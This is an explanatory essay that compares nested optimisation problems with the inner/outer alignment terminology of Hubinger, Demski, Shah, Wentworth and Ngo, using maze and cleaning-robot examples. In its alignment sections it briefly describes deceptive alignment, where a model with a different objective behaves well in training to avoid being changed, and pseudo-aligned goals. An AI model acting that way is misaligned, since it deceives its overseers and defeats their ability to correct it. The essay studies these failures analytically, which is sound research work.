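# Inner and Outer Problems in Bilevel Optimisation Compared with Inner and Outer Alignment

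## Background: training objectives and nested optimisation problems

Bilevel optimisation is the study of optimisation problems that contain a second optimisation problem. Setting road tolls is an example. Drivers choose their routes to keep their own costs, including tolls, low, so a city must work out where drivers will go before it can judge a toll. Researchers often call the city's problem the outer problem and the drivers' problem the inner problem.

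AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people intend, also has an inner and an outer problem. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines outer alignment as agreement between the training objective and what the system's designers want. It defines inner alignment as agreement between the training objective and the objective that the trained system itself pursues, if it pursues one.

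In optimisation, an "inner" problem is a minimisation nested inside another. In alignment, by contrast, Hubinger and colleagues called one problem inner because it lies entirely within the machine learning system, and the other outer because it concerns the fit between that system and the humans outside it. The two pairs of terms are easy to confuse because each involves two objectives that can differ, and people who train neural networks use both.

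Some recent papers bring the two vocabularies closer still. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026), the outer level chooses a reward and the inner level trains a system on it, which closely resembles the alignment picture. *ARCANE* (2025) presents alignment itself as a bilevel problem. An AI "manager" gives objectives to AI "workers", which optimise them, and the manager must pick objectives whose results serve the people concerned. In *Misaligned by Design* (2025), the economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues define a third pair of terms, external and internal alignment. Internal alignment in their sense holds when training produces a model that does as well as possible on the loss function it was given. This is a condition on how well the training worked, and a model could meet it without having any goal of its own.

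Optimisation has a second set of names for its outer and inner problems. In *Bilevel Optimization*, a University of Toronto lecture, Grosse (2022) uses the terms "outer (or upper)" and "inner (or lower)". Calling the nested problems "upper level" and "lower level" leaves "inner" and "outer" free for alignment.

### Objectives, training and reward

An objective function gives every candidate solution a score, and optimisation is the search for the candidate with the best score. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces the idea with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. One possible score for a value of p, the coin's unknown probability of heads, is the probability that a coin with that p would produce exactly this result, which is 1140 p¹⁷(1 − p)³. The score is about 0.001 for a fair coin and peaks at about 0.243 when p = 0.85, so 0.85 is the best estimate by this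 standard. Hanada says that no theorem singles out this standard. People use it because they find it natural, and anyone who prefers another is free to argue for it. People also choose the objectives for the largest AI systems.

A neural network has many more adjustable numbers, called parameters, than the coin's single p. Suppose the task is to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, and the network is a formula that turns them into an output, which should be near 0 for a dog and near 1 for a cat. The objective is now a loss function, also called a cost function, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a collection of labelled examples, called the training data.

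The usual way to do this is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For a large network, one computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, takes a step, and repeats this many times with new batches. People choose the loss, the data and the network's architecture, but gradient descent produces the final parameters.

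A low loss on the training data may mean only that the network has memorised them. Researchers therefore measure performance on test data, which are kept out of training. Hanada warns against the common mistake of comparing several network designs on the test data and keeping the best one. The choice then fits the test data too, so they no longer show how well the network will do on new cases. A separate set, the validation data, is used for such choices. Choosing a design by its validation loss is a bilevel problem when each design must first be trained on the training data.

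Reinforcement learning uses a reward function instead of labels. The system acts in an environment, and the reward function assigns a number to what happens. The system's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the total reward it collects on average.

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent moves through mazes and receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes is red. A policy that heads for doors and a policy that heads for red things therefore earn identical rewards in training, so the reward doesn't favour either. If the agent is then placed in mazes with blue doors and other objects that are red, the door-seeking policy still earns 1, but the red-seeking policy goes to a red object instead of the door. A difference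 like this between training inputs and the inputs a system meets in use is called a distribution shift.

### The bilevel problem and where it came from

Write u for the upper-level variable and w for the lower-level variable. A bilevel problem has this form:

choose u to minimise F(u, w), subject to the condition that w minimises f(u, w) for that u.

F is the upper-level objective and f is the lower-level objective. First, someone chooses u. Solving the lower-level problem with u held constant then gives w, and F is evaluated at the pair (u, w). Whoever chooses u cannot set w directly and can change it only by changing the lower-level problem.

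In their survey *Bilevel Learning*, Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues state a more general version in which both variables may be restricted to given sets. They write S(u) for the set of lower-level solutions at a given u, the response set, and call the problem well-posed when S(u) has exactly one member for every u. In that case w is a function of u, which Grosse calls the best-response function, w = r(u). Substituting it into F turns the nested problem into the ordinary one of minimising F(u, r(u)) over u alone. Most methods now used for nested problems in machine learning start from this substituted form.

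The definition does not require F and f to be related. In a min–max problem, where one side tries to lower a quantity and an opponent tries to raise it, f is −F. In *Bilevel Optimization*, a tutorial on machine-learning applications, Hong (2026) treats min–max problems as a special case and regards the freedom to give the levels separate goals as the main thing the bilevel form adds.

The structure is much older than its name. Heinrich von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, published in German in 1934 and in English in 2010, analyses a market in which one firm, the leader, commits to an output before a second firm, the follower, responds. Suppose the price exceeds the unit cost by 4,000 minus the two firms' total output. If the leader makes q units, the follower earns most by making (4,000 − q)/2. Knowing this, the leader makes 2,000 units and earns 2 million, while the follower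 makes 1,000 units. The leader earns more by moving first and anticipating the follower's response than it would if both firms chose at the same time, when each would make about 1,333 units and earn about 1.78 million.

The bilevel problem entered mathematical optimisation in 1973, when Bracken and McGill published *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*. The title is a fair definition of the problem. Their early applications were military. Grazzi and colleagues note, as a minor historical point, that specialists now classify the problem in that paper as semi-infinite programming, which has finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints.

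The terms "bilevel" and "multilevel" date from a 1977 World Bank report, *Multi-level programming and development policy*. In it, Candler and Norton split economic policy into a "behavioral" problem, forecasting how an economy will react, and a "policy" problem, choosing among the possible outcomes. Existing models handled one problem or the other. Their algorithm handled two distinct objective functions together, and they tested it on a model of Mexican agriculture. The results suggested that the technological frontier, meaning everything the sector could physically produce, may be quite irrelevant to policy because it leaves out the preferences of the people who make production decisions.

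Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same structure largely on their own. In 2000 Yoshua Bengio used gradients to tune the settings of a learning algorithm, and Chapelle and colleagues did the same soon afterwards. According to Grazzi and colleagues, neither paper mentions bilevel optimisation or Stackelberg games. They credit Kristin Bennett and her co-authors with connecting the two literatures in a series of papers from 2006 to 2010.

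### A worked example

Take these two objectives:

f(u, w) = (w − u)² + w²

F(u, w) = (w − 3)²

We can think of u as a target that a manager sets and w as the amount a worker delivers. The first term of f penalises the worker for missing the target, and the second penalises effort. The manager cares only about w and wants it to be 3.

The first step is to solve the lower level with u fixed. The derivative of f with respect to w is 2(w − u) + 2w, or 4w − 2u, which equals zero when w = u/2. The second derivative is always 4, so this is the only minimum, and the worker delivers half the target for any value of u.

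Substituting the worker's response, u/2, into F gives (u/2 − 3)². The manager minimises this by setting a target of u = 6, which brings it to zero. The worker then delivers 3, exactly the result the manager wanted.

Setting u = 3 because the manager wants 3 is a mistake, since the worker then delivers 1.5 and F is 2.25.

| Target u | Delivery w = u/2 | Worker's loss f | Manager's loss F |
|---|---|---|---|
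| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0 |

The manager's best choice leaves the worker with a loss of 18, the highest in the table. But f serves only to determine w once u is fixed, so a higher loss at one target than at another doesn't make that target a worse choice for the manager. Minimising f over both variables together would give u = w = 0, the worst row for the manager.

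So the two objectives are meant to differ, and a good choice of u makes use of the difference. A target of 6 is right even though it is not what the manager wants, because the manager knows that the cost of effort will halve it.

Autor and colleagues found a version of this with real loss functions. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, on the assumption that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They compared two methods: building that ratio into the training loss, and training with an ordinary unweighted loss, then adjusting the network's predictions for the ratio. The second method achieved a lower weighted loss at every stage of training and in every run. They explain that weighting pushes all predictions towards pneumonia, after which the network gains little by distinguishing X-rays more finely. They found the same result in a second application, sorting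 everyday images. Two applications cannot show how often weighting makes results worse, but they do refute the general assumption that the best loss to train on is the one the designer wants to be low.

The two levels differ more in some problems than in others. In *Gradient-based Bi-level Optimization for Deep Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022) distinguish problems where both levels use the same formula on different data, usually training data for the lower level and validation data for the upper, from problems where the formulas have nothing in common. The objectives can also differ for a practical reason. *Optimization Encoders* (2026) concerns networks that adapt to each new set of observations by taking a few gradient steps. Their lower-level objective must be computable from what the system can observe in use, while the upper-level objective may use supervision that exists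 only during training.

### The hypergradient

Substitution worked in the example because the lower-level solution can be written as a formula. A neural network's training problem has no such formula. One could still try many values of u, train to completion for each, and compare the results, but the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of upper-level variables. Gradient descent on u scales far better. It requires the hypergradient, which is the gradient of F with respect to u, including the effect of u on F through changes in w.

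Let F_u stand for the slope of F in u with w held still, and F_w for its slope in w with u held still. The chain rule gives

dF/du = F_u + F_w · dw/du

F_u is the direct effect of u, and the other term is its indirect effect through w. The difficult part is dw/du, the rate at which the lower-level solution changes with u.

Implicit differentiation finds that rate without a formula for w. At a lower-level minimum the slope of f in w is zero:

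f_w(u, w) = 0

This is true at every u, provided that w moves along with u to the new minimum. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as u changes, and so its total derivative with respect to u must be zero too:

f_wu + f_ww · dw/du = 0

Rearranging gives

dw/du = −f_wu / f_ww

The mixed derivative f_wu measures how much a small change in u changes the slope of the lower-level objective at the current w. The curvature f_ww measures how quickly that slope changes as w moves. A small change in u therefore shifts the minimum a long way when f_wu is large in magnitude and f_ww is small but positive.

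In the worked example, f_w is 4w − 2u, so f_wu = −2, f_ww = 4 and dw/du = 2/4 = 1/2, which agrees with the solution w = u/2. Since F does not contain u, F_u is zero. F_w is 2(w − 3), so the hypergradient is 2(w − 3) × 1/2 = w − 3. At the mistaken target u = 3, where w = 1.5, the hypergradient is −1.5, so raising the target lowers the manager's loss. Gradient descent from there with a learning rate of 1 moves u to 4.5, then 5.25, then 5.625, halving the distance to 6 at each step.

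Without the term that passes through w, the hypergradient in this example is zero everywhere, so the target would stay at 3. Grosse notes that F_u is typically zero when one tunes regularisation, the extra penalties that keep a network from memorising its data, because the validation loss does not include those penalties. In a toy problem from Hong, the error from ignoring w's response to u is harder to see. There F = ½(u − 3)² + ½(w − 1)² and f = ½(w − u)², so minimising f always gives w = u. The best choice is u = 2, with F = 1. A procedure that alternately improves u with w fixed and w with u fixed instead settles stably at u = 3, where F = 2, with no visible sign of a problem.

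With many parameters, the same formulas hold for matrices. The curvature f_ww becomes the Hessian, a square matrix of second derivatives, and dividing by it becomes multiplying by its inverse. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so practical methods never build it. They solve the corresponding system of linear equations approximately, using only products of the Hessian with a vector, which automatic differentiation computes efficiently. Grazzi and colleagues report that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the resulting error in the hypergradient is at most proportional to the errors left in the lower-level solution and in the linear system.

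Unrolling is another way to compute the same derivative. One runs gradient descent on f for a fixed number of steps, treats the whole run as a formula for w in terms of u, and differentiates that formula with the chain rule. In the example, with a learning rate of 1/8 and a start at w = 0, each step replaces w by w/2 + u/4. The derivative dw/du is then 1/4 after one step, 3/8 after two and 7/16 after three, approaching 1/2. Unrolling is easy to program and can tune the learning rate itself, which implicit differentiation cannot. Its drawback is that the computer has to store every intermediate step in memory. Grosse considers the methods largely interchangeable wherever both apply.

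### What the theory takes for granted

Both methods assume that the lower-level problem is at or near its solution. Implicit differentiation starts from f_w = 0, which is false anywhere else. Unrolling gives an exact gradient, but of F at the point where the run stopped. In the example, w is u/4 after a single step, so the target that yields a delivery of 3 appears to be 12. If the lower-level descent then runs to its end, w becomes 6 and F becomes 9, which is no better for the manager than setting no target. Tuning against three steps gives a target of about 6.86 and, once the descent finishes, an F of about 0.18. Grosse (2022), in *Bilevel Optimization and Generalization*, warns of the same problem in real training, where an upper-level choice tuned against a shortened run may work badly once the lower-level optimiser runs for longer or is replaced by a different one.

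The theory also usually assumes that the lower-level solution is unique. The standard condition that guarantees this is strong convexity, which requires f to curve upwards in w by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Simple statistical models with a regularisation penalty satisfy it, but large neural networks do not, because many different parameter settings reach the same training loss. The upper-level problem can be hard even when the lower-level solution is unique. Grazzi and colleagues give the example F = w with f = (w − (u³ − u))². Here F is linear in w, f is strongly convex in w, and the lower level has the single solution w = u³ − u. Substituting this solution into F leaves u³ − u to minimise, which has a local minimum near u = 0.58 but decreases without limit as u becomes more negative. Gradient descent that starts to the right of the local minimum converges to it.

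The remaining assumption is that somebody has specified both F and f. It is seldom stated separately because it is part of the definition, but Chen and colleagues explicitly limit their survey to neural networks "with an explicitly defined objective function". The hypergradient depends on this assumption because obtaining f_wu and f_ww requires a formula for f or a program that computes it. A record of which w came out for each u could supply an estimate of r(u), and hence of dw/du, but it would not determine f. For instance, the function (w − u/2)² has the same solution at every u as the worker's objective in the example, even though it contains no cost of effort.

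## What inner and outer alignment mean, and the rival definitions

In a bilevel problem, somebody has specified both objectives. In machine learning, programmers specify the training objective, but nobody specifies what the trained network will pursue, if it pursues anything. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" to describe this situation. Other researchers have since defined the terms differently, so the same failure can count as inner under one definition and outer under another.

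### The original definitions

Hubinger and colleagues begin with the difference between what a system is optimised for and what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for an object that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective function represented explicitly inside it. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works inside, not on what its behaviour achieves. An ordinary image classifier is like the bottle cap in that training has optimised it to make few errors, but it runs no search of its own.

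Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of a network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and its base objective is the loss or reward it uses to select parameters. The trained network may be an optimizer too. For example, it might predict the results of several plans and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose is its mesa-objective. A network that doesn't run a search has no mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it. Programmers set the base objective directly, whereas the mesa-objective is whatever criterion training found that led to good performance.

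A system's behavioural objective is what it appears to optimise. Formally, it is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the system's behaviour. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, "1 if the brick does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise", but it is uninformative. A mesa-optimizer's behavioural objective is more informative because the network selects its outputs to score well on its mesa-objective. Once training has ended, those outputs no longer depend on the base objective.

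In these terms, outer alignment is the match between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but not on all the data it may encounter later. In the maze example with red training doors, a network that plans routes to red objects is pseudo-aligned. When the doors are blue, it still navigates well but heads for the wrong objects.

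Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways pseudo-alignment can arise, mostly using cleaning robots as examples. In proxy alignment, the network optimises something that was correlated with the base objective in training. A robot whose mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors well until it discovers the soil in a potted plant. In approximate alignment, the network represents the base objective with some error because it cannot represent it exactly. In suboptimality alignment, the network does well in training because of a mistake, so its objective need not even be similar to the base objective. For example, a robot that aims to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence may clean because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and it will stop when it learns the truth.

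The words "inner" and "outer" refer to the inside and outside of the machine learning system. Neither refers to a nested mathematical problem, although the same paper does contain one. If the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective, then

θ* = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = the π that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π for a policy, E for the expected value, and O_base and O_mesa for the base objective and the mesa-objective. Training selects parameters by how well the policy they produce scores on the base objective, and that policy is the one that scores best on the mesa-objective the parameters encode. This is formally a two-level problem, but the names "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" do not come from it. The formula also leaves out people's intentions, which are one of the two things that outer alignment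 compares.

### Mesa-optimisation and meta-optimisation

Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer, such as a learning system that tunes the settings of gradient descent, has the task of producing a good base optimizer. It works one level above the base optimizer, while a mesa-optimizer works one level below.

Meta-optimisation and mesa-optimisation also arise differently. In meta-optimisation, the task is optimisation itself, so somebody has set out to build an optimiser. Mesa-optimisation can arise on any task where an internal search is useful, and the programmers may not know that it has occurred. Tuning a learning rate against validation loss is a bilevel problem, and it is meta-optimisation in this sense. It adds a level above gradient descent, whether or not a search has developed within the model being trained.

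Some research involves both bilevel optimisation and inner alignment. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang and colleagues trained a network that could solve extremely varied environments without explicit retraining for each one. They argue that the network must therefore be running a learning procedure of its own. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that, of all machine learning research, such work came closest to producing mesa-optimizers. They presented their own analysis as speculative and said that inner alignment is not a concern if mesa-optimizers turn out to be very unlikely.

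### Whether an inner failure requires a search

The requirement for an explicit internal search soon drew criticism. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that most human optimisation is implicit, so the definition excludes humans, the supposed standard example. The definition also excludes simple networks that learn the wrong goal without searching.

Suppose developers reward an agent for getting out of mazes, and every training maze has a green cell immediately to the left of the exit. Some also have other green cells. The agent learns to go to a green cell, step to the right and, if it is not out, look for another green cell. This gets it out of every training maze. After deployment, it meets mazes with no green cell beside the exit and keeps looking for green cells indefinitely.

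Two different networks could behave like this. One could search through possible routes for one that ends at a green cell, while the other could have a stored response to each situation and never compare routes. Under the 2019 definition, only the network that searches has an inner alignment problem, even if both make identical moves in every maze.

Evan Hubinger defended the definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and that researchers can say little about the insides of networks, so a behavioural definition might be easier to work with. Hubinger replied that behaviour in training cannot distinguish a model that will generalise well from one that won't. Which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to favour some solutions over others that score equally well, and this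 bias acts on the model's internals. Estimating how often training will produce optimizers therefore requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. He also expects training to favour search, because search is fairly simple and generalises well. This argument is a good reason to study internal structure, but a weaker reason to give the planning agent's failure a different name from the identical failure of the agent with stored responses.

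In Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), inner alignment still applies only to mesa-optimizers, but a broader term covers the other cases. An agent is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. It is intent aligned if the best policy for its behavioural objective would be impact aligned, whatever mistakes the agent itself makes. The remaining definitions build on these:

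- An objective function is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned.
- An agent is objective robust if the best policy for its behavioural objective also serves the base objective acceptably.
- A mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if the same is true of its mesa-objective.
- An agent is capability robust if it continues to perform well on its own behavioural objective in new conditions.

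"Infinite data" means that the model achieves the lowest possible loss on every data point it ever encounters, including those it meets after deployment. Outer alignment is then a property of the objective function alone. A reward for making as many paperclips as possible fails the test, since even unlimited data would not make it a good objective. The definitions fit together as follows:

inner alignment → objective robustness (for mesa-optimizers)

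outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment + capability robustness → impact alignment

Here, inner and outer alignment together ensure that a system has acceptable aims, but not that it pursues them competently in new conditions. A system that runs no search can also be safe without being inner aligned. In the maze case, the reward for getting out is outer aligned, provided that people want the agent to get out. The planning agent has an inner alignment failure, and the agent with stored responses has an objective robustness failure.

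The chain of implications is the main attraction of this scheme, but some of the implications are vague. A critical review posted under *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* gives the example of an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher's aims are fine and the outcome is terrible, so by the third implication the researcher must lack capability robustness, but the reviewer could not say in what sense. The reviewer also finds it far from clear what "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" is, and the definition of a behavioural objective depends on it.

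Abram Demski would instead widen the definition of a mesa-optimizer. His *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) distinguishes mesa-searchers, which run an internal search, from mesa-controllers, which steer effectively towards an objective by any means, including memorised strategies. He would count all of them, arguing that two equally effective systems are equally concerning, however they work. He also doubts that anyone can say where search ends, since brute-force search shades into heuristic search, then into methods such as binary search, then into calculus, which finds a solution directly, and finally into lookup tables. If systems without search are less dangerous, he sees them as an easier case of the same problem.

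Richard Ngo objected that this definition includes any highly competent policy. Demski agreed and proposed excluding totally myopic systems, roughly those that answer each question without steering the world in any direction, though he was unsure how to define this. He also argued, against his own proposal, that a system without an explicitly represented goal may misbehave in one situation, but there is little reason to expect it to misbehave in the same direction in others. If so, an explicit goal may matter more than either search or competence. Both maze agents still count under the wide definition, since each steers towards green cells over many steps.

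Rohin Shah says inner alignment fails when circumstances change and a system generalises catastrophically, behaving as though it were optimising something other than what people want. His definition does not require the system to perform a search or represent a goal. In a compact version, from a comment under a post by John Wentworth, outer alignment means that the reward function encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, and inner alignment means that the learned policy behaves well on the deployment distribution. Both maze agents fail the second test. MIT's *Week 3*, a course page on inner alignment, also uses the term broadly, covering mesa-optimisation, goal misgeneralisation and deceptive alignment. In deceptive alignment, a model with a different objective behaves well in training so that training will not change it.

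The main advantage of Shah's approach is that one can check it from behaviour. A later reply in the same thread criticises Hubinger's use of infinite data to judge outer alignment, because anyone claiming that a method achieves outer alignment must then consider every situation that could arise. The commenter would rather leave "all possible situations" to inner alignment. But a definition based on generalisation puts a rare, strategically timed failure in the same class as ordinary error. Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) points out that a guarantee of very few errors might still allow one at a critical moment. Shah's emphasis on catastrophe partly answers this objection, but the usual measures of generalisation, which average over errors, do not.

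### Whether the training data belong to the objective

The debate so far concerns what must be inside the network. Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) disagrees with the others about when training itself has failed. It argues that, once outer alignment holds, an inner failure can result only from imperfect optimisation.

The argument starts from the policy π* with the highest expected reward over the training distribution. Suppose training produces a policy that contains a harmful inner optimizer. This policy must score either as well as π* or worse. If it scores as well, the training setup gives the highest possible score to a harmful policy, so outer alignment has failed. If it scores worse, training has missed a higher-scoring policy, so optimisation has failed.

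Whether a failure counts as inner or outer depends on how outer alignment is defined. Wentworth's definition requires performance in training to be a good proxy for performance in deployment, for every system that training could select. The green-cell agent gets out of every training maze, so if getting out is all that earns reward, it is already optimal. Its failure is then an outer one, whether or not the agent plans. By the same reasoning, Wentworth classes deceptive alignment as an outer failure if the deceptive policy is optimal in training, whereas Hubinger classes it as an inner failure.

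Inner alignment then covers only the case where an inner optimiser exploits a weakness in the training algorithm and persists even though a better-scoring policy exists. Wentworth calls this problem conceptually easy, since the solution is to optimise fully. In practice it may be very hard, because gradient descent does not evaluate every possible policy.

Ngo replied in the comments that training can never reproduce every condition of deployment, so Wentworth's definition would make almost any failure that first appears in deployment an outer alignment failure. That would include most of the threats that worry alignment researchers, in which an AI gains access to capabilities it did not have in training. Wentworth answered that the two environments need not be identical, as long as training produces systems that are robust to the changes that matter. Hubinger added that his own definition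 of outer alignment had always referred to all the data a model might encounter, not only the training data.

Wentworth later added an update to the post, accepting that the others' definitions divide the subject reasonably, though he still found the names misleading. He restated his argument with generalisation as a separate condition:

outer alignment + no generalisation error + full optimisation → alignment

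On this account, mesa-optimizers add a separate problem only where they exploit flaws in the training algorithm. This conclusion still holds when the definitions change, so the dispute is about more than wording.

In 2021, in a comment on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Wentworth gave a better argument for including the data. If someone training an image classifier swaps "true" and "false" in the loss formula, the objective is plainly wrong. Swapping the same labels in the dataset has exactly the same effect, so he sees no line between a bad objective and bad training data. The green-cell case fits this argument well, because if the training data included mazes without the green marker, the two goals would no longer earn the same reward.

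Demski replied that a problem can be inner and outer at once, and that the argument assumes a well-defined optimisation problem, in which one has all the information needed to score each candidate. Training is often optimisation under uncertainty, where that information is missing. Practitioners may stop training early because they expect a model with a slightly worse training score to do better on new cases. They then do not want the stated objective fully optimised, so a definition that treats every shortfall from the optimum as a failure fits their practice poorly.

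### Behaviour, causes and goals

Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) offers several definitions, which he calls framings, and recommends switching between them. His Framing 1 takes a policy that earned high reward in training and tests it in a new environment without further training. If the policy behaves incompetently, its capabilities have failed to generalise. If it behaves competently but undesirably, the failure is outer when the original reward function would give that behaviour a high reward, and inner when the reward would be low. The green-cell agent earns nothing in a maze it never leaves, so its failure is inner whether or not it plans.

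Framing 1 is the easiest to connect to mainstream machine learning, since it refers only to behaviour and reward. But it requires applying the old reward function to the new environment. When the change is large, such as a move from simulation to the real world, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function, and they can score the same behaviour differently. A commenter also pointed out that "competent" cannot mean "earning high reward", because Framing 1 allows competent behaviour with low reward. It cannot mean "desirable" either, so someone still has to judge what the agent is competent at.

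Ngo's next version, Framing 1.5, classifies misbehaviour by its cause: outer failures come from incorrect training rewards, and inner failures come from inductive biases. One could try to measure this by how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. In the maze case, the agent did get out each time, so the rewards were all correct, which suggests an inner failure. Ngo accepts that the classification is rough, because rewards and biases both contribute to everything a policy does.

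Framing 2, which Ngo mainly uses, defines a policy's goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with the policy's estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. Jan Leike has also proposed a definition in terms of internal representations. As evidence that such representations exist, Ngo cites an agent that DeepMind trained to play the video game Quake III, which had individual neurons that responded when an opponent took its flag. A misaligned goal is an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. A policy without goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. Ngo accepts this less precise definition because he thinks Framing 1 focuses too much on failures of existing systems and too little on those of more goal-directed future systems.

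Ngo's most speculative version, Framing 3, deals with systems that continue to learn after deployment. If new rewards can quickly change a system's goals, then a bad outcome is mainly the fault of the rewards people chose during deployment, and he calls it an online outer failure. If the goals resist change, earlier rewards or inductive bias explain the outcome. How quickly the goals must change to count as an outer failure depends on how fast the system could cause a catastrophe. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger similarly said that in continual training each new input is a small deployment, because the system must act on it before any correction arrives.

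### The maze agent under each definition

Another version of the maze case separates the definitions further. Suppose some of the training mazes also lack the green marker, and the developers stop training while the agent still fails in those. The agent's policy is the same as before, but the mix of mazes is now the same in training and deployment.

| Definition | New mazes, agent plans | New mazes, stored responses | Same mazes, training stopped early, agent plans |
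|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, and Hubinger's 2020 version | Inner | Not inner | Inner |
| Demski's wide definition | Inner | Inner | Inner |
| Shah | Inner | Inner | Probably not inner |
| Wentworth's original post | Outer | Outer | Inner |
| Ngo, by behaviour (Framing 1) | Inner | Inner | Inner |
| Ngo, by goals (Framing 2) | Inner | Neither, if it represents no goal | Unclear |

The last column reverses the verdicts of Shah and Wentworth. Shah's definition concerns what happens when circumstances change, and here they do not. For Wentworth this is the true inner failure, because a better-scoring policy existed and training did not reach it. Ngo's Framing 2 does not clearly classify this case, because the cause may be too little training rather than wrong rewards or a strong bias.

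The planning agent has the same policy and internal goal in the first and last columns, but Wentworth's position implies that its failure is outer in one and inner in the other because the training mazes differed. This seems wrong if inner alignment is supposed to describe the agent, but makes sense if the term describes how well the training process worked.

### What a mapping onto bilevel optimisation depends on

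Any mapping between the two vocabularies must therefore state which definition of alignment it uses and what that definition is for. According to a comment on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, people use the terms both for two kinds of threat and for two conditions that would together be sufficient for safety. Only the second use requires the pair to cover everything that can go wrong.

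Under the original definition, a mapping between bilevel optimisation and alignment needs a counterpart to the mesa-objective. Bilevel theory starts with a specified lower-level objective and describes how its solution depends on the upper level. According to Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, however, the central difficulty of inner alignment is that researchers know hardly anything about how the training objective relates to the objective of any mesa-optimizer it produces. Shah's definition compares behaviour under two sets of conditions and does not require a second objective inside the network, so the lower-level objective may have no counterpart.

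Wentworth's definition comes closest to the language of optimisation, with a specified objective, a specified data distribution, a best solution and a training process that may fall short of it. An inner failure in this sense resembles a lower-level solver that stops before reaching the minimum. It also resembles a failure of what Autor and colleagues call internal alignment, although Wentworth is concerned with shortfalls that involve an inner optimizer. The resemblance to bilevel optimisation covers only one level, because Wentworth's outer alignment concerns whether the best-scoring policies are good, which does not by itself set up a second optimisation problem above the first.

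## Matching the two vocabularies level by level

The most common mapping between the two vocabularies treats training as the outer problem and the trained model as the inner one. An introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *mesa optimization explain it like i m 10 edition*, calls gradient descent the outer optimizer, then relates the outer alignment problem to gradient descent and the inner alignment problem to the mesa-optimizer. If the model performs search, this partly matches a bilevel problem, with training on the upper level and the model on the lower. If it doesn't, there is no lower level. Whether or not the model searches, the word "problem" means something different in each field.

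### Counting levels

Ordinary training has one level:

choose θ to minimise L(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss. The trained policy is the solution to this problem, not a second problem. Running the network means computing an output from θ and an input, which is not in itself optimisation. A second level requires a second optimisation problem whose solution the first has to take as given. Tuning the training settings adds such a problem. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, put those settings on the outer level and call the training loss the "inner" objective.

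Some researchers count levels differently. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, treat plain gradient descent as a one-level procedure and gradient descent with momentum as a two-level one. Momentum keeps a running total m of past gradients and moves the weights by that total:

new m = old m + η × gradient

new θ = old θ − new m

The new m is also the value that minimises −m × gradient + (m − old m)²/(2η). Setting the derivative to zero gives −gradient + (m − old m)/η = 0, which is the update rule. One can therefore describe momentum as a small optimisation inside a larger one. Behrouz and colleagues order such levels mainly by how often each part of the system updates. They note in a footnote that their levels describe the optimisation procedure, whereas in classical multilevel optimisation the problems themselves form a hierarchy.

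In the comparison with alignment, the small objective for m does not count as an additional goal, because it only restates the update rule. Many formulas can be rewritten as the solution of some minimisation in this way, so counting all such rewritings is a poor guide to how many goals the system has.

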